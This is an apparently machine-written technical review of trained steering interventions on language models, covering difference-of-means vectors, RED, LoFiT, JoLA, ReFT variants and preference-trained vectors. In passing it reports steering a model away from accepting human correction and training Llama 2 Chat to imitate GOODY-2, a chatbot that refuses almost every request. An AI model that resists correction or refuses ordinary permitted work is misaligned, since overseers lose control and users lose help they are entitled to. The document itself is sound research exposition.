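# Trained multi-layer interventions on language models: representation fine-tuning and optimized steering vectors

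## Hidden states, steering vectors and what it means to train one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. People who want to change its behaviour usually change either the text it receives or its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Steering instead edits the model's hidden states, the intermediate vectors that the network computes between input and prediction, and leaves the text and weights unchanged. Some steering edits come from simple averages over recorded hidden states. For others, gradient descent, the procedure that also set the weights, finds the numbers that make up the edit, often for several layers of the network at once. These trained edits include steering vectors and a family of methods called representation fine-tuning, or ReFT.

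### Hidden states and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is called a hidden state, written $h_i^{(l)}$, and is a list of $d$ numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a $d$ of 4,096.

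Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens' hidden states into the current token's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Each part computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and every later layer takes its input from it. They also point out that a contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

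After the last layer, $m$, a matrix $W$ turns the final token's hidden state into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_n^{(m)})$$

A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to probabilities. To generate an answer, the model selects a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

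An intervention is a function that replaces a hidden state with an edited one during the forward pass, at chosen layers and token positions. The simplest kind adds a fixed vector:

$$h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)} + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards some behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. Since the residual stream is a sum, all the layers above $l$ receive the altered state. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, compare such vectors to bias terms, the constants a network adds at fixed points in its computation. They made their own vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. When they added the scaled difference while the model continued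 "I hate you because", the continuation turned into a declaration of love.

### The standard recipe: averaging over pairs

One pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector. The recipe that most later work takes as its baseline averages over hundreds, and it comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. One of their questions asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They write the question out twice, end one copy with the letter that shows the target behaviour and the other with the opposite letter, and record the hidden state at the letter each time. The two copies differ in nothing else, so subtraction should cancel topic and wording. Averaged over $N$ pairs, the result is

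$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{+,i}^{(l)} - h_{-,i}^{(l)}\right)$$

This is the difference of means: the average hidden state with the behaviour minus the average without it.

The formula gives a candidate vector for every layer, so researchers have to choose which layer to use. Panickssery and colleagues tried each layer of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, with multipliers of 1 and −1. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They then varied the multiplier at the best layer, keeping the range narrow because larger values made the text visibly worse. During generation, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

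On multiple-choice questions, this works well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1. For sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy. Steering had modest side effects on general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 across the steered runs.

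Computing the vector requires only forward passes and took under five minutes on one graphics processor. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still describes the difference of means as a widely used estimator. Searching over layers and strengths takes more work, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) aims to shorten that search. The search can also give misleading results. Panickssery and colleagues swept the layers at one constant multiplier, although hidden states generally grow in length from layer to layer, and they acknowledge that a different strength might have suited a different layer.

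### What the average minimises

Other vectors are available from the same pairs, for instance the direction in which the differences vary most, or the weights of a classifier that tells positive states from negative ones. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason to prefer the average. Suppose the job of $v$ is to carry each negative state onto its positive partner, and the penalty for missing is the squared distance:

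$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$$

Their theorem states that the minimiser is $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$, the difference of means.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $\delta = h_+ - h_-$ for the difference within a pair and $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\delta]$ for its average. Split $\delta - v$ into $(\delta - \mu) + (\mu - v)$ and expand the square. The cross term is $2(\mu - v)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\delta - \mu]$, which is zero because $\delta$ averages to $\mu$. What remains is

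$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert \mu - v\rVert^2$$

The first term does not contain $v$. The second is zero when $v = \mu$ and positive otherwise. (Im and Li get there by setting the gradient, $2v - 2\mu$, to zero and noting that the loss is convex.)

The first term measures how far the individual pairs scatter around their average, and no fixed vector can shrink it. When the pairs point in very different directions, $\mu$ is still the best fixed vector but may fit them poorly. Extracted vectors do fail in practice, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric predictors of the failures.

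Im and Li compared the vectors on seven behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, all at layer 13. On multiple-choice questions, the difference of means performed best for all seven. For corrigibility, the acceptance of correction, it reached 90% accuracy, against 82% for the classifier's weights. On free-form answers judged by GPT-4, the classifier's vector produced the larger gap between positive and negative steering for three of the seven behaviours, including corrigibility (7.58 points against 2.28). These results come from one model and one judge, but they suggest that a vector that is optimal for the squared loss does not always have the strongest effect on written answers.

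The loss compares hidden states at a single layer and does not depend on the words that the model goes on to produce. The later layers do not simply pass $v$ along to the output. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that once someone adds $v$ at layer $q$, each later layer computes its own contribution from an altered input through non-linear functions, so the state at a later layer is not the old state plus $v$. Two vectors equally far from $\mu$ have the same squared loss but may change the output by very different amounts.

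The recorded states can also misrepresent the behaviour. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, took a question from the wealth-seeking data of Panickssery and colleagues about whether to keep a buried hoard of gold or report it. They appended the letter of the greedy answer, applied the wealth-seeking vector and had Llama 2 continue the text, but the model advised against keeping the gold. The hidden state at an appended letter shows how the model represents having read that letter, and it may not resemble the state from which the model would write a greedy answer itself.

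The loss also does not cover inputs that need no steering. It starts only from negative states, but in use the vector is added to every input. Im and Li separately examined questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. On these questions, steering with the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points.

### Changing the loss

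Training a vector keeps the edit $h + \alpha v$ and replaces the squared distance with a loss on the model's output. The basic loop is short:

1. Freeze all the weights. Set $v$ to zero, so that the edited model starts out identical to the original, or to small random numbers.
2. Run the model on a prompt $x$ with the edit switched on.
3. Score the result against a target response $y$. The plainest score is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_t \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is small when the edited model finds each successive token of $y$ likely.
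4. Backpropagate, that is, work out by the chain rule how the loss would respond to a small change in $v$.
5. Move $v$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss, change nothing else, and repeat with further examples.

In step 4 the chain rule gives a simple answer. If $\tilde h_i = h_i + v$ is the edited state at position $i$, and $P$ is the set of edited positions in one layer, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_{i \in P} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde h_i}$$

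The gradient for $v$ is the sum of the gradients at the edited states, each backpropagated through all the layers above, including their non-linearities. Every update requires a backward pass and the memory to run it.

The same loop can train a vector that is added at several layers. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) freezes a model, starts $v$ at zero and trains $v$ to make a chosen response such as "cat" more likely. It adds the same vector at every token position in all but the lowest few and highest few layers, and caps the vector's length to keep the edit small. Cao and colleagues run the loop at one layer with a different score, which rises when the vector makes a response with the target behaviour more likely and a response with the opposite behaviour less likely.

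The idea of training a steering vector is older than the averaging recipe. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether adding the right vector to a frozen model's hidden states could make it produce any given sentence. Despite the title, these vectors are trained, whereas "extracted" usually describes vectors computed from activations without gradient descent. They used a small GPT-2 with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and trained one vector per sentence to maximise that sentence's probability. They then gave the model a start token and the vector, and compared the output with the target using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and gives a perfect match a score of 100.

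Recovery was close to perfect in the middle of the network. At layer 6, the score was 100 with the vector added at every step and 99.8 with it added only at the first step. The score was 34 at the embedding and under 7 just before the output matrix. Adding the vector in all the layers at the first step scored 91.7, lower than adding it at the single middle layer, so using more layers did not by itself improve recovery, at least when they all shared one vector.

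Subramani and colleagues calculate that the vector occupies 1,536 bytes and a 128-word sentence about 896, so the vector has room to store the text outright. To test for this, they also trained vectors for shuffled sentences and random strings of tokens. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random strings. This means that recovery depends partly on what the model has learned about language, though it does not rule out that the vectors also memorise text.

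In the same paper, Subramani and colleagues tried to turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones. They averaged the trained vectors of positive sentences, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the review's own vector. Small multiples had no effect, while large ones often changed the sentiment but could make the text repeat itself. Steering methods have had this problem ever since.

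A vector that reproduces one sentence has little practical use, and Cao and colleagues call running a separate optimisation for every sample highly impractical for larger models. Later work trains one vector on many examples of a behaviour so that it applies to prompts outside the training set. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) lists the language-modelling objective, which goes back to Subramani and colleagues, and newer preference objectives. It labels the difference of means, by contrast, "optimization-free".

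### Four choices and two questions

*ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention by a function, a set of token positions and a layer. A trained intervention also needs a loss to train the function and a strength for the edit. Strength is hard to separate from the number of positions edited, so the two count as one choice here. The methods so far differ on all four choices: the form of the edit, the training signal, the layers, and the positions together with the strength.

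| Method | Form | Signal | Layers | Positions and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | fixed vector | none (an average) | one, from a sweep | all tokens after the prompt; strength set by hand |
| Subramani and colleagues | fixed vector per sentence | likelihood of the sentence | one or all | first step or every step; strength learned within the vector |
| Cao and colleagues | fixed vector | preference between two responses | one | all tokens; multiplier set at use |
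| *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* | one vector shared by the layers | likelihood of the response | most | all tokens; capped length |
| *ReFT* | low-rank map of the hidden state | likelihood of the output | a tuned set | first and last few prompt tokens; no separate multiplier |

One question is whether trained edits spread over several layers justify the extra work by producing the intended behaviour more reliably than an average computed at one layer, and with less damage to the text's fluency. The argument from the loss gives some reason to expect that they do, but a trained vector could also overfit its training responses.

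The other question is where steering ends and fine-tuning begins. A single added vector looks nothing like fine-tuning, but a low-rank map at many layers, trained by cross-entropy on a task's answers, looks much like LoRA. LoRA is the common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained matrix to each of a set of frozen weight matrices, and *ReFT* describes one of its variants as LoRA applied directly to hidden states. If the two methods can do the same things, it is unclear what we gain by calling one of them steering.

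## The form of the edit: from an added vector to a low-rank map

Gradient descent can only find edits that the chosen formula can express. The most restrictive formula in common use is the added vector, $h + v$. It moves every hidden state by the same distance in the same direction, whether or not the state already has the property the vector is meant to supply. Training a separate vector for each layer gives more shifts, but each one is still constant. Any variation in their effect from prompt to prompt comes from the non-linear layers that follow.

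*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains the vector's strength $\alpha$ and direction $v$ as separate parameters. This changes how training proceeds, but $\alpha v$ is still a single vector, so the edit is still limited to a constant shift. An edit that varies from one state to another has to depend on the state it edits.

### Scaling plus bias

A cheap way to do this is to multiply the state before adding to it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, call their version RED and give it two trained vectors per layer:

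$$h' = s \odot h + b$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Training starts with $s$ at all ones and $b$ at all zeros, so the edit initially changes nothing. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the method trains 262,144 parameters. By Wu and colleagues' count, that is about 25,700 times fewer than full fine-tuning trains.

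If a coordinate of $s$ is 0.5, a state with the value 2 there loses 1, and a state with the value 0.2 loses only 0.1. But each coordinate's change depends only on that coordinate. If the model stores one feature of a two-dimensional state along (1,1) and another along (1,−1), no choice of $s$ doubles the first feature and leaves the second unchanged, because scaling either coordinate affects both features.

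The formula can also act at different places in a layer. Wu and colleagues apply it to the feed-forward output before it joins the residual stream. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) writes it for the layer's complete output. When the stream is a plain sum, the bias has the same effect in both places, but the scaling does not. A factor of 2 doubles one layer's contribution if applied to the feed-forward output, but everything accumulated in that coordinate since the embedding if applied to the complete output.

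RED did well for the number of parameters it trains. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the small model RoBERTa-base averaged 84.3 with RED, 84.7 with LoRA, which used roughly fifteen times as many parameters, and 85.6 with full fine-tuning. On a task of turning structured data into text, GPT-2 medium reached a BLEU score of 64.9 with RED and 67.4 with LoRA.

### Edits to selected attention heads

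The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head produces a short output vector $z$, and a matrix projects these outputs together into the residual stream. An edit to one head is therefore more local than an edit to the stream.

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) uses training to choose which heads to edit. It first gives every head a scaling vector $A$, which changes the head's output from $z$ to $(1 + A) \odot z$, and trains these vectors on the task with a penalty that keeps most of their entries small. It then ranks the heads by the length of $A$ and keeps the top few per cent. Finally, it discards the scaling vectors and trains an offset vector $v$ for each chosen head, so that the output becomes $z + v$.

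Since the projection into the residual stream is linear, an offset on a head's output adds a fixed vector to the stream. The edit is therefore an added vector again, but confined to the directions that the head can write to. Yin and colleagues edit 32 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so they train only 4,096 numbers, as many as in a single vector for the residual stream.

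Their experiments also compare edits that have the same form but get their values in different ways. Inference-Time Intervention, an older method, selects heads with a linear classifier and adds extracted vectors to them. With Llama 2 7B, it scored 33.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, and 34.5% on MQuAKE, a test of reasoning from altered facts. When Yin and colleagues kept that method's choice of heads but trained the vectors instead of extracting them, the scores rose to 57.1% and 73.8%. Training vectors on randomly chosen heads gave 46.6% and 71.9%, so on these tests the scores depended far more on training the vectors than on the choice of heads.

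Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, merge the two stages. Their method, JoLA, edits the output of each head as

$$z' = (1 + g_m m) \odot z + g_a a$$

where $m$ is a scaling vector, $a$ an offset, and $g_m$ and $g_a$ are gates between 0 and 1. With both gates at 0, the head works as before. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes most of them to exactly 0 during training, so the choice of heads, the choice between scaling and offset, and the vectors themselves all come out of one training run. When Lai and colleagues tested the two operations separately, offsets improved performance more than scalings did.

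Lai and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per dataset, and JoLA had the best averages on all their measures. LoFiT did badly, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 40.0% without training to 27.8%, although Yin and colleagues had found LoFiT roughly equal to LoRA. The results may disagree partly because Lai and colleagues averaged each method over five hyperparameter settings, which penalises methods that need careful tuning.

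### Low-rank maps

A scaling vector touches every coordinate but cannot mix them. A low-rank map can work along any direction, but only along a few at a time. *ReFT* defines two such maps, and DiReFT has the shorter formula:

$$\Phi_{\text{DiReFT}}(h) = h + W_2^\top (W_1 h + b)$$

Both matrices have $r$ rows of $d$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank, and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers. At rank 1, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are single directions. The map takes the dot product of the state with $W_1$, adds $b$, and moves the state along $W_2$ by the result. If $W_1$ is zero, the edit is an ordinary steering vector, $b$ times $W_2$. Otherwise the size and sign of the shift depend on the state.

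RED and the low-rank maps can make some of the same edits, but each can also make edits the other cannot. RED can rescale thousands of coordinates by different factors, which DiReFT at low rank cannot do. Unlike DiReFT, though, RED cannot use the hidden state's component along one direction to set how far it moves along another.

The other map, LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), comes from interpretability research, from an experiment for locating information in hidden states. Suppose that a model processes "The capital of France is" and, separately, "The capital of Italy is". Call the hidden states at some layer and token $h$ and $s$. If a researcher replaces $h$ with $s$ and the model now answers "Rome", then the state at that point carries the information about the country. Replacing the whole state is crude, however, since the information may occupy only a few directions. The distributed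 interchange intervention replaces just those:

$$\text{DII}(h, s, R) = h + R^\top (Rs - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are $r$ orthonormal directions, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. $Rh$ and $Rs$ are the coordinates of $h$ and $s$ along these directions. The formula replaces $Rh$ with $Rs$, which comes from the other prompt. Researchers train $R$ to make the expected answer as likely as possible after this swap.

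In an experiment, the counterfactual prompt supplies $s$. Someone who wants the model to do a task better has no such prompt and does not know what the coordinates ought to be. LoReFT fills the gap by learning them. It replaces $Rs$ with a linear function of the current state, $Wh + b$:

$$\Phi_{\text{LoReFT}}(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$, $W$ and $b$ are all trained, and the model stays frozen. Multiplying the edited state $h'$ by $R$ shows what the edit does. Orthonormal rows mean that $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix, so

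$$Rh' = Rh + (Wh + b - Rh) = Wh + b$$

The edit sets the coordinates of $h$ along the rows of $R$ to $Wh + b$ and leaves the component of $h$ orthogonal to those rows unchanged.

For example, in three dimensions with rank 1, let $R = (1,0,0)$, $W = (0,1,0)$ and $b = 0.5$. The edit then sets the first coordinate to the second coordinate plus 0.5.

- For $h = (2,1,0)$, the target is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and the current value is 2. The edit subtracts 0.5 and gives $(1.5, 1, 0)$.
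- For $h = (0,1,0)$, the target is again 1.5 and the current value is 0. The edit adds 1.5 and also gives $(1.5, 1, 0)$.

The steering vector $(-0.5, 0, 0)$ handles the first state correctly. Adding it to the second state gives $(-0.5, 1, 0)$, so the two states remain as far apart as before. The vector shifts the first coordinate by a fixed amount, whereas LoReFT sets it to a value that depends on the second coordinate. If the second coordinate were 3, for example, LoReFT would set the first to 3.5.

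Setting a coordinate can destroy information. In the example, the edit overwrites the first coordinate and $W$ gives it no weight, so the two states become indistinguishable to later layers at that position. LoReFT can avoid this loss. With $W = R$, the old coordinates cancel out of the formula and the edit becomes $h + R^\top b$, a plain steering vector. With $W = 0$, the edit sets the chosen coordinates to fixed numbers, and with $b = 0$ as well, it erases them.

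*ReFT* presents DiReFT as LoReFT with parts removed to save training time, namely the orthonormality and the subtraction of $Rh$. That sounds like a weaker edit, but a little algebra shows that it isn't. LoReFT is the same as $h + R^\top((W - R)h + b)$, which has the form of DiReFT with $W_2 = R$ and $W_1 = W - R$. In the other direction, any $W_2^\top$ factors into $R^\top T$, where $R$ has orthonormal rows and $T$ is a small $r \times r$ matrix. Then

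$$W_2^\top(W_1 h + b) = R^\top(Wh + b' - Rh), \quad W = TW_1 + R, \quad b' = Tb$$

At equal rank, the two formulas therefore describe the same set of edits. If one outperforms the other in an experiment, the difference must come from the training or the settings.

The subspace view does make it convenient to train separate rows of $R$ for separate tasks. One demonstration trained four rows of a rank-8 edit to a LLaMA model on completing sentences in German and the other four on following instructions. With both groups switched on, the model answered English questions with lists of advice in German. The evidence is a few printed examples, with no measurement of how often this works.

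### Functions, positions, layers and the parameter count

*ReFT* defines an intervention as a triple $\langle \Phi, P, l \rangle$ of the function $\Phi$ and the token positions $P$ and layer $l$ at which it acts. A ReFT method is a set of these interventions, each with its own parameters. Two interventions at the same layer cannot share a position.

Let $L$ be the chosen set of layers. The tied variant uses one function per layer for all the positions:

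$$I_{\text{tied}} = \{\langle \Phi, P, l\rangle \mid l \in L\}$$

The untied variant trains a separate function for every combination of position and layer:

$$I_{\text{untied}} = \{\langle \Phi, \{p\}, l\rangle \mid p \in P,\ l \in L\}$$

With ten positions and four layers, there are 4 functions if they are tied across positions and 40 if they are not. *ReFT* recommends tying as much as possible, since this saves parameters and sometimes also improves results.

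Parameter count is only a rough guide to an intervention's capacity. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, one steering vector at every layer takes $32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ parameters. LoReFT has two $r \times d$ matrices and $r$ biases, or $2rd + r$ parameters, which is 32,772 at rank 4. Tied LoReFT at four layers therefore has 131,088 parameters, only 16 more than the steering vectors. The vectors add a constant shift at every layer, while LoReFT changes four coordinates at each of four layers by an amount that depends on the hidden state, and does not intervene at the other 28.

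| Edit | Formula | Parameters per site at width 4,096 | How the change depends on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added vector | $h + v$ | 4,096 | not at all |
| RED | $s \odot h + b$ | 8,192 | each coordinate on its own value |
| LoFiT | $z + v$ | 128 per head | not at all |
| JoLA | $(1 + g_m m) \odot z + g_a a$ | 256 per head, plus gates | each coordinate on its own value |
| DiReFT or LoReFT, rank 4 | low-rank map | 32,772 | up to four directions, on the whole state |

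A single rank-4 LoReFT intervention can noticeably change how a model responds. *ReFT* demonstrates this with an intervention at layer 15, applied to the last prompt token, that makes Llama 2 Chat imitate GOODY-2, a parody chatbot that refuses almost every request on ethical grounds. Training used five example answers and took less than 30 seconds.

### The 2024 experiments

The main experiments in *ReFT* are from 2024 and use the models of that time: LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, and the two sizes of RoBERTa. The tasks are commonsense questions from eight datasets, arithmetic word problems from four, open-ended instructions, and GLUE. The comparison includes LoRA and its refinement DoRA, adapters (small trained modules inserted into the network), prefix-tuning (trained vectors placed in front of the input), RED and, for some tasks, full fine-tuning. The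 average accuracies for the two LLaMA models were:

| Method | Parameters trained (7B) | Commonsense, 7B | Commonsense, 13B | Arithmetic, 7B | Arithmetic, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 0.039% | 64.6 | 68.4 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| Parallel adapters | 3.542% | 72.3 | 81.5 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| LoRA | 0.826% | 74.7 | 80.5 | 46.9 | 51.1 |
| DoRA | 0.838% | 78.1 | 81.5 | not reported | not reported |
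| DiReFT | 0.031% | 79.0 | 82.2 | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| LoReFT | 0.031% | 80.2 | 83.3 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

LoReFT scored highest on commonsense questions, with about one twenty-seventh of LoRA's parameters, and also scored highest on instruction following. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2 7B's answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 85.6% of the time after training with LoReFT, 81.7% with RED, 81.5% with LoRA and 80.9% with full fine-tuning. LoReFT still reached 84.1% with half the parameters. The methods scored about the same on GLUE, where RoBERTa-large averaged 88.2 with LoReFT, 88.1 with LoRA and 88.6 with full fine-tuning.

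The headline claim is that LoReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The low end matches the GLUE runs, and the high end matches the half-size instruction run, where LoReFT trained 0.0019% of the model and LoRA 0.1245%. The share reported for the full-size instruction run, 0.0039%, is a little puzzling. The run's best settings are rank 4, four layers and tied functions, which should give the 131,088 parameters above, but the reported share is about twice that.

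The ReFT researchers chose the settings for both reasoning benchmarks with LLaMA 7B on 300 problems held back from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They reused those settings, except for the number of training rounds, for the 13-billion-parameter model and the commonsense tasks. This was stricter than tuning directly on test data, which they criticize much of the literature for doing. However, they copied most of the baseline scores from earlier papers, so the methods did not all run with the same code and tuning budget. LoReFT also trained for more rounds than LoRA and DoRA. A rerun with the number of rounds matched lowered its commonsense average only slightly, to 79.5 for the smaller model, still well above LoRA.

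The arithmetic results are weaker, by more than the averages suggest. On GSM8K, LoReFT solved 26.0% of the problems with the 7-billion-parameter model, while LoRA solved 37.5%. With the larger model, the figures were 38.1% and 47.5%. LoReFT's one clear advantage in this group was on AQuA, where it scored 21.4% against LoRA's 18.9% with the smaller model. AQuA is a multiple-choice set with five options per question, so both scores are about what guessing would produce. The ReFT researchers had tuned their settings on GSM8K problems, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the weak arithmetic results.

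These tasks require the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. LoReFT edits only prompt tokens, and *ReFT* suggests that the edit's influence fades as the text grows longer. LoRA acts on every token. The gap may therefore depend more on which positions are edited than on the low-rank form, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Re-tests from 2026 are less favourable to ReFT. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that their own trained edit consistently beats ReFT. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), rank-1 ReFT outperforms rank-1 LoRA in two of four settings and does worse in the other two.

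### How much the form matters

A smaller experiment in *ReFT* bears more directly on the choice of formula. It keeps the arithmetic tasks, positions, layers and training settings of LoReFT, and changes only the function:

| Function | What it does | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h + R^\top b$ | adds a fixed vector | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| $h + R^\top(b - Rh)$ | sets coordinates to fixed values | 37.1 | 47.4 |
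| $h + R^\top(Wh + b)$ | shifts by an amount that depends on the state | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| $h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$ | LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Setting coordinates instead of shifting them raised the average by 6 points in the smaller model and 8 in the larger one. Letting the values depend on the state added another 5 or 6 points in the smaller model but only about 2 in the larger. By the algebra above, the last two functions can produce the same set of edits, and their scores differ by less than the variation between runs.

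The fixed vector might score somewhat better with its own tuning, since the settings came from a search for LoReFT that was not repeated for the simpler functions. It also gains nothing from the extra rows of $R$, because $R^\top b$ is one vector at any rank. Still, a gap of 10 or 11 points is large for tuning alone to explain, at least on a task where the right edit plausibly differs from problem to problem. A simpler edit may be enough for steering towards a style or a topic.

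Even a very small edit can memorise a long passage. *ReFT* reports a test with a rank-1 edit that sets a single coordinate to a fixed value at one layer, on the last prompt token, using 4,097 parameters in LLaMA 7B. After training on the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the edited model reproduced 2,048 tokens of the book without error for most choices of layer. For random tokens the limit was 128. As with the trained sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues, much of the recall evidently comes from the frozen model, which had very likely seen the book in its original training. A good score on the training responses is therefore weak evidence that an edit has learned a general behaviour, even when the edit is tiny.

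A rank-1 map is already strong, and higher ranks do not always help. *ReFT* therefore recommends starting low, around rank 4, and suggests that slower convergence may be the reason. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* also found mixed results when it trained ReFT on separate tasks. Going from rank 1 to rank 8 raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 80.1% in one setting and lowered it from 84.9% to 64.2% in another.

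In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) saw steadier gains with DiReFT on Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset. They edited all the tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, and the average score on later tests rose from 46.4 at rank 1 to 50.6 at rank 4 and 52.7 at rank 16, then fell slightly to 52.3 at rank 64. They chose DiReFT because they found it the most effective version, although LoReFT had been the stronger method in *ReFT*.

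## The training signal: imitation, preference and reward

Nearly all the edits compared so far got their values from the same loss, the likelihood of a given answer. A different loss can lead the same formula to a different edit. For a steering vector $v$, all the losses on the model's output share one ingredient:

$$g_y = \nabla_v \log p_v(y \mid x)$$

This is the direction in which a small change to $v$ raises the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ fastest. Each update moves $v$ along a weighted sum of such directions. The losses differ in which responses the sum includes and how much weight each gets, so they need different data.

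### Imitating responses that show the behaviour

The next-token loss includes only one response, which shows the behaviour and has a weight of 1. With learning rate $\eta$, the update is $v \leftarrow v + \eta g_y$.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the developers of RED, use this loss as a baseline for their own in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. Their task comes from AxBench, a benchmark in which the model must include a concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", in its answers to unrelated instructions. Each concept has 72 instructions, paired with answers by GPT-4o mini that include the concept.

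Imitation needs only one response per prompt, but the loss counts every token of it. An answer about the weather that mentions apple trees consists mostly of tokens about the weather. A vector shared by many prompts will mainly encode what the responses have in common, including both the concept and GPT-4o mini's usual length, tone and layout, because the loss does not distinguish the concept from these other features.

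### Bi-directional preference optimization

A second response to the same prompt helps to separate them. In bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), Cao and colleagues train on a question $q$ with a response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. They adapt the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model's weights on such pairs.

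Let $\pi_v$ be the model with $v$ added at one layer and $\pi_0$ the unsteered model. The effect of $v$ on a pair is

$$\Delta(v) = \log\frac{\pi_v(r_T \mid q)}{\pi_0(r_T \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_v(r_O \mid q)}{\pi_0(r_O \mid q)}$$

It is positive when the vector helps the target response more than the opposite one. The loss is

$$L(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\,\Delta(dv)\big)\right]$$

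where $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $d$ is a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. When $v$ is zero, the margin is also zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

Here is one step with invented log-probabilities:

| | $r_T$ | $r_O$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −42 | −30 |
| With $+v$ | −38 | −31 |
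| With $-v$ | −45 | −29.5 |

If $d = +1$, the vector has raised the target response by 4 and lowered the opposite one by 1, so $\Delta = 5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The update is

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\beta\,(1-\sigma(0.5))\,(g_T - g_O)$$

and the factor $\beta(1-\sigma(0.5))$ comes to 0.038. Suppose that $v$ has two coordinates, with $g_T = (2,1)$ and $g_O = (-1,1)$. The difference is $(3,0)$, so the step pushes $v$ along the first coordinate only. The second coordinate would make both responses likelier by the same amount, and it cancels. Imitation would have pushed along $(2,1)$ and so would have changed the second coordinate too.

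If $d = -1$, the model runs with $-v$. The target response falls by 3 and the opposite one rises by 0.5, so $\Delta(-v) = -3.5$. The sign in front makes the margin positive, at 0.35. The two minus signs also cancel in the gradient, so the update again moves $v$ towards the target response and away from the opposite one.

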